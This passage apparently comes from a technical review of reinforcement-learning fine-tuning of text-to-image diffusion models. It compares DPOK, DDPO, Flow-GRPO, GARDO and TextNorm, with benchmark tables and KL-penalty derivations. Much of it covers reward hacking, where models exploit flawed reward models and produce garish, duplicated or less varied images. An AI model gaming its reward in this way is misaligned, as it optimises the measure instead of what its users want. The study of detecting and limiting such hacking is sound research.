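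The gains were much larger than DPOK's. On GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check images against their prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 63% to 95%. Its counting score rose from 50% to 95%, and its score for placing objects correctly from 24% to 99%. The reward came from the detector and fixed rules in this experiment, so these gains aren't evidence about learning from human feedback. The team trained another version on PickScore, a reward model based on human comparisons.

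Liu and colleagues credit the decision process to DDPO. They cite DPOK in a list of policy gradient methods and cite Lee and colleagues under reward-weighted regression. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that GRPO reduces to a policy gradient with a KL penalty when every update uses fresh images. DPOK has the same basic form, but this doesn't show that one came from the other, because language-model researchers had combined reinforcement learning with a KL penalty before either method existed.

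Flow-GRPO also let researchers test the original argument for online training, that it can go beyond what the base model already makes. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) gave the base model 32 attempts at each GenEval prompt and compared the results with the trained model's images. For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, the base model almost always succeeded at least once, and training had mainly made those successes more frequent. Except on spatial relations, picking the best of eight images from the base model recovered 90% of the gain from training.

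For spatial relations, by contrast, the base model never solved 31 of the 100 prompts in 32 attempts, while the trained model solved those prompts 93% of the time. So online training can teach a model something new. The effect was smaller for attribute binding, which means giving each of two objects the right colour. The trained model made at least one correct image for nine of the ten prompts that the base model never solved, but only 24% of its images for those ten were correct.

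Zhang and Liu's explanation gives a reason to train on many prompts. If a model always gets a prompt wrong, it has no successful images to reinforce, but it can still improve on that prompt by learning from others that fail for the same reason. Black and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2023, when their model learned to draw prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" that the original model had never got right. DPOK's single-prompt models had no other prompts to learn from.

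New skills also appeared slowly in Zhang and Liu's own training run on spatial prompts. After 26,000 images, training had helped little more than one extra attempt would have, and clear progress on previously unsolved prompts came between 44,000 and 78,000 images. DPOK's longest runs used 50,000 images. The comparison is loose because the model, algorithm and prompts were different, but it suggests that much of DPOK's gain may have come from succeeding more often on prompts the model could already solve.

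Some researchers have returned to learned value functions. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, argue that GRPO's single score for a whole image is too coarse. They train a copy of the diffusion model to predict the final reward from a noisy version of the image, the same quantity DPOK's value function estimated. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the GenEval scores were 0.16 for the base model, 0.55 for DDPO, 0.59 for GRPO and 0.64 for their method. They cite DPOK as an earlier online method, but they contrast their critic with ones that judge decoded images.

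Papers on new training methods, such as *DenseGRPO* (January 2026) and *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (November 2026), still cite both of the 2023 papers that Abbeel co-authored.

The link to released models is weaker. According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the developers built reward models from human preference data and used them to train the image generator with an adapted form of GRPO. They credit that algorithm to three papers from 2025 and 2026. Ban and colleagues, who trained the released models FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4 on human votes and checklists, cite neither DPOK nor Lee and colleagues.

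Ban and colleagues also train without a policy gradient on the denoising steps. Their method, DiffusionNFT, has the model generate new images and then trains it on them with a version of the ordinary flow-matching loss, which moves the model towards high-reward images and away from low-reward ones. This is closer in form to the reward-weighted training of February 2023 than to DPOK, but it uses newly generated images and trains the model away from bad ones instead of only giving them less weight.

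## Reward overoptimization and the attempts to restrain it

After Lee and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion with their reward model, its images matched prompts better, but the tuning also had unwanted effects. For some prompts, the images were oversaturated and no longer looked like photographs. Images sometimes showed an object twice, and those generated from the same prompt varied less.

The team suspects that pictures with very saturated colours ranked highly in its training set. This is plausible because the labellers were judging mainly image-text alignment, and a garish green dog matches "A green colored dog" at least as well as a natural-looking one. The team also blames the narrow range of its human data, and suggests that future raters look for specific faults, such as oversaturated colours, wrong animal anatomy and violations of physics. More ratings of the original kind might have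 made the reward model more accurate without fixing the colours.

### Training on ordinary images

In the first paper, Lee and colleagues tried to limit overoptimization with a pre-training term, which continued the model's training on ordinary captioned pictures. To see how much this helped, they added the training data in stages and measured the average reward on their 120 evaluation prompts and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) at each stage.

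FID uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of features, then compares the average and spread of these features between generated and real images. It rises when the generated images look unnatural or too much alike. The team calculated it using 40,504 captioned photographs from MS-CoCo.

| Training data | FID (lower is better) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
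| Human-labelled images | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| The same, plus unlabelled generated images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus ordinary captioned pictures | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Training on the labelled images alone nearly doubled the FID. Adding the unlabelled images improved both the FID and the reward, which fits the team's view that the model had overfitted to a small set. Adding the ordinary pictures lowered the FID further without reducing the reward. Together, the two additions reversed about 78% of the increase in FID.

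The average reward comes from the same reward model that weighted the training images, so it can't expose that model's mistakes. The FID result is also somewhat biased toward the pre-training term, because FID measures closeness to real pictures and the term trains the text-to-image model on real pictures.

### DPOK's KL penalty

Fan and colleagues used a different anchor, the original model itself. Ideally, they would have charged the tuned model for KL(p_θ(x_0|z) ‖ p_pre(x_0|z)), the divergence between its finished images and the original's for the same prompt. But that requires the probability of a finished image, which is impractical to compute because it adds up every path of noisy versions that could have led to the image:

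p_θ(x_0|z) = ∫ p_θ(x_{0:T}|z) dx_{1:T}

Whole paths are easier to handle than finished images. Discarding information can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the images is at most the divergence between the paths. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Both models start from the same pure noise, so the starting point adds nothing. This gives

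KL(p_θ(x_0|z) ‖ p_pre(x_0|z)) ≤ Σ_t E[KL(p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t, z) ‖ p_pre(x_{t−1}|x_t, z))]

Each term on the right compares two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ_t, so it equals ‖μ_θ − μ_pre‖²/(2σ_t²). For a single value in the image, predictions half a standard deviation apart add 0.125 to the term, and those a full standard deviation apart add 0.5.

If the sum is small, the two models must produce similar images. The sum can be large even when the images are similar, because two models can reach the same image through different intermediate steps. The penalty therefore also discourages some harmless changes.

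The full objective, which training minimises, is

L(θ) = −α · E[r(x_0, z)] + β · Σ_t E[KL(p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t, z) ‖ p_pre(x_{t−1}|x_t, z))]

For the single-prompt models, the team set α to 10 and β to 0.01. A reward gain of 0.1 then lowers the objective by 1, enough to offset a summed divergence of 100. That is far more than the 0.64 for the toy model that drew 99% brown dogs, but the sum covers every value at every step. With 50 steps and the 16,384 values in one of Stable Diffusion's compressed images, it averages about 0.00012 per value per step, equivalent to a shift of 1.6% of a standard deviation. For training on many prompts, the team cut β to 0.001, so the same gain would offset a divergence of 1,000.

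Fan and colleagues also simplified the gradient of the penalty to save computation. An early denoising step affects which noisy versions of the image the model reaches later, and so how much the two models differ there. The simplified gradient leaves out this effect, but they report that it already works well.

### Penalties for supervised training, and the green rabbit

For the supervised models, the team derived two practical penalties from the reverse divergence, KL(original‖new). Minimising this divergence amounts to imitating all of the original model's images equally.

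KL-D adds a constant γ to every reward, which makes the weights more even. In the earlier example of "four wolves in the park", setting γ = 2 changes the four images' shares of the total weight from 47%, 32%, 16% and 5% to 29%, 26%, 23% and 21%. KL-O does not change the weights. It adds a separate penalty, equal to γ times the squared difference between the tuned and original models' denoising predictions.

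Fan and colleagues tested these penalties on the prompt "A green colored rabbit", averaging scores over 50 images from each model. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. With a KL penalty, the model scored well on both ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, while the supervised models improved on one only by doing worse on the other. A strong KL-O penalty reduced the visual faults but lowered the ImageReward score considerably. KL-D also tended to lower that score, and even a large γ barely improved the images' appearance. The team chose KL-O for its main comparison.

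According to Fan and colleagues, the difference probably arises because the two penalties apply to different images. In online training, the penalty applies to the images the model is currently generating. In supervised training, it applies only to a fixed set from the original model, so the tuned model can drift on images outside that set without penalty.

They conclude that DPOK reaches high rewards and keeps image quality "without over-optimization issue". The rabbit experiment supports only the narrower claim that the penalty prevented visible damage on one prompt over a run of 20,000 images. Overoptimization tends to appear as training continues, so a longer run might have shown it. Both scores came from models, one of which had supplied the training reward, and nobody asked people to compare rabbits made with and without the penalty. The team did not measure the variety of the images,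 although Lee and colleagues had seen it fall. The models trained on many prompts had a weaker penalty and no unpenalised version for comparison.

### How far the reward models could be trusted

Fan and colleagues expected many users to train on openly released reward models, and they urged thorough documentation of those models' biases and failures. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*. Its authors include Kimin Lee and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, who worked on both 2023 papers, but not Abbeel.

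The team built a benchmark called TIA2 (Text-Image Alignment Assessment). It contains 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 for each of 550 prompts. Three people labelled each image good or bad, and the majority decided. The team measured how well several scores separated good images from bad ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a random good image scores higher than a random bad one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

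| AUROC | Varied prompts | Counting | Pairs of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

On counting, ImageReward misranked about one pair in three, somewhat worse than the one in four that Fan and colleagues had found with their own prompts and images. A model trained heavily to maximize such a score has many errors to exploit.

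Overoptimization could occur even without training, when the reward was only used to select images. Kim and colleagues picked the highest-scoring image out of 16, 64 or 256. When BLIP-2 scored the images, the chosen ones got worse as the pool grew. Choosing from 256 images makes any image at most 256 times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the original model is at most ln 256, or about 5.5. Staying close to the original model therefore doesn't guarantee that overoptimization will be avoided when the reward is poor.

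### TextNorm

Kim and colleagues' remedy, TextNorm, compares an image's reward for its own prompt with its rewards for similar but different prompts. Lee and colleagues used the same formula for prompt classification while training their reward model, but TextNorm applies it to the scores of a model that is already trained.

Suppose the prompt is "three deer" and the alternatives are "four deer" and "two deer". These rewards are made up, and the temperature is 0.2:

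| Image | "Three deer" | "Four deer" | "Two deer" | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four deer, attractive | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| Three deer, plain | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

For the prompt "three deer", the reward model gives the wrong image a higher raw score because that image is more attractive. TextNorm reverses the ranking because the reward model scores the same image even higher for "four deer".

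The method depends on good alternative prompts. For simple prompts, a rule can swap the number, and for more complex ones the team had a language model write alternatives based on mistakes that image generators often make. In a test on PickScore, random alternatives lowered the average AUROC from 0.764 to 0.641, while the language model's alternatives raised it to 0.780. Combining the corrected scores of PickScore and ImageReward raised the average to 0.822, so most of the improvement came from using two reward models. The TextNorm figures in the benchmark table include this combination. They may also slightly overstate the method's performance, because the team tuned its settings on the benchmark's data.

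In human evaluations, supervised training with TextNorm won about twice as often as it lost on image-text alignment, with similar image quality. Reinforcement learning with DDPO improved alignment even more but worsened image quality. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because their annotators had mainly judged whether images matched their prompts, and reinforcement learning optimises harder for whatever the reward measures. Lee and colleagues had explained their own loss of fidelity in much the same way. TextNorm made the reward a better measure of alignment, but the reward still left out much of what makes an image look good.

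### Later tests of the KL penalty

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) cite DPOK as a standard example of using a KL penalty against reward hacking, the name that most later papers use for overoptimization. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps with GenEval as the reward. They then scored the results with HPSv3, which had played no part in training, and measured how much images for the same prompt differed:

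| Model | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Trained without a penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Trained with GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The ordinary penalty prevented the damage but removed almost half of the gain in GenEval. In a second experiment, which rewarded legible text, the penalty similarly lowered the text score from 0.92 to 0.86 while raising the HPSv3 score from 8.32 to 9.89.

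Abbeel and his colleagues also argue that the penalty discourages the model from learning to do anything the original could not. To test this, they trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original managed 1% of the time. The model trained with no penalty succeeded 28% of the time, and one with a weak penalty did almost as well, at 27%. A penalty four times as strong cut the success rate to 9%.

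GARDO applies the penalty only to the images whose training reward looks least reliable, roughly 10% of each batch. It identifies them by comparing the training reward with two other scores, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. If an image scores higher than 90% of its batch on the training reward but only 30% on average on the other two, the gap of 60 percentage points suggests that the training reward is wrong. GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the tuned model, and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

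Liang and colleagues are more critical of the ordinary penalty. In their experiments it slowed the growth of the reward, but models trained with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards. They report this as an observation, without scores.

The two findings are compatible. He and colleagues compared models after equal numbers of training steps, when the penalised model had a lower reward and so had done less to exploit it. Liang and colleagues compared models at equal rewards, after the penalised one had caught up. A standard result that He and colleagues use helps to explain why the penalty doesn't fix a bad reward. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible model satisfies

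p*(x) ∝ p_pre(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two images, and the reward model wrongly scores the worse one 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1, the trained model is e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely to produce the worse image as the better one. With β = 0.2, it is about 1.6 times as likely. A stronger penalty reduces the bias toward the worse image but never reverses it.

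In DPOK's objective, the weights of 10 and 0.01 are equivalent to β = 0.001, and the factor becomes e^100. This estimate is rough because DPOK penalises an upper bound on the divergence, but it suggests that the penalty would not have prevented overoptimization if training had continued indefinitely, and that stopping after 20,000 images helped prevent it.

GARDO's results show that a model can reach the same reward with less reward hacking. Even without its diversity bonus, GARDO matched the unpenalised model on GenEval and scored 8.61 on HPSv3, compared with that model's 6.91. But unlike an ordinary KL penalty, GARDO uses two extra scores to identify where the reward might be wrong.

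### Hacking across different rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared four rewards: a human preference score, an object detector, a fine-tuned vision-language model, and the preference score and detector together. They used each to train Janus-Pro, which builds images piece by piece instead of by denoising. Training mostly improved the kind of quality the reward measured and often harmed other kinds. The preference score led to garish colours, while the detector and the vision-language model led to simple scenes centred on one object. All four rewards led to structural faults such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets.

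This did not always make the model worse overall. When GPT-4o judged the images on a separate benchmark, training on the preference score raised the smaller Janus-Pro's realism from 0.36 to 0.45 but lowered the larger model's from 0.55 to 0.47.

Hong and colleagues then collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had visible faults, and checked how often each model gave the other image the higher score. ImageReward did so for 68% of the pairs. An aesthetic predictor from the LAION project did so for only 42%, worse than guessing. Fan and colleagues had used a LAION aesthetic predictor to check the quality of DPOK's images, so the steady scores they reported are weak evidence that the images were free of such faults.

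### Other remedies

Hong and colleagues address this with an extra reward, ArtifactReward. They ask a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic faults and use the probability of "no" as the score. They needed only about 200 example images to find a good wording for the question, and the resulting reward was right on 80% of the pairs. Adding it to the preference score raised the smaller model's realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55, partly because the colours became less exaggerated.

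Other groups have changed the penalty or the training itself. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that if the reference model follows the tuned model too closely, the tuned model can drift and exploit the reward. GARDO runs this risk because it periodically replaces the reference, though it uses other scores to limit the danger. Zhu and colleagues also use a moving reference in their main objective, but they add a KL penalty tied permanently to the original model. They adjust the penalty's strength according to the reward, so the model can learn quickly at first but has less freedom to exploit errors later.

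In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) first train only a few early denoising steps, which have the most influence on the final image, and gradually add more. While generating training images, they drop unpromising paths and branch promising ones. They report a higher CLIP score than competing methods at any given level of diversity, while DDPO's images became cartoonish and oversaturated as the reward rose. Comparing methods at equal diversity avoids one problem with the KL results, where a method could look better merely because it learned more slowly.

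Liang and colleagues train on several rewards at once. When they used GenEval alone, their model often drew the right objects against an empty or simplified background, and adding a human preference score restored the scenery. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training on GenEval, a preference score and CLIP together gave a GenEval score of 0.92, compared with 0.98 for GenEval alone. The extra rewards delayed reward hacking, but with enough training the model could still come to rely on shortcuts, so they also recommend stopping early.
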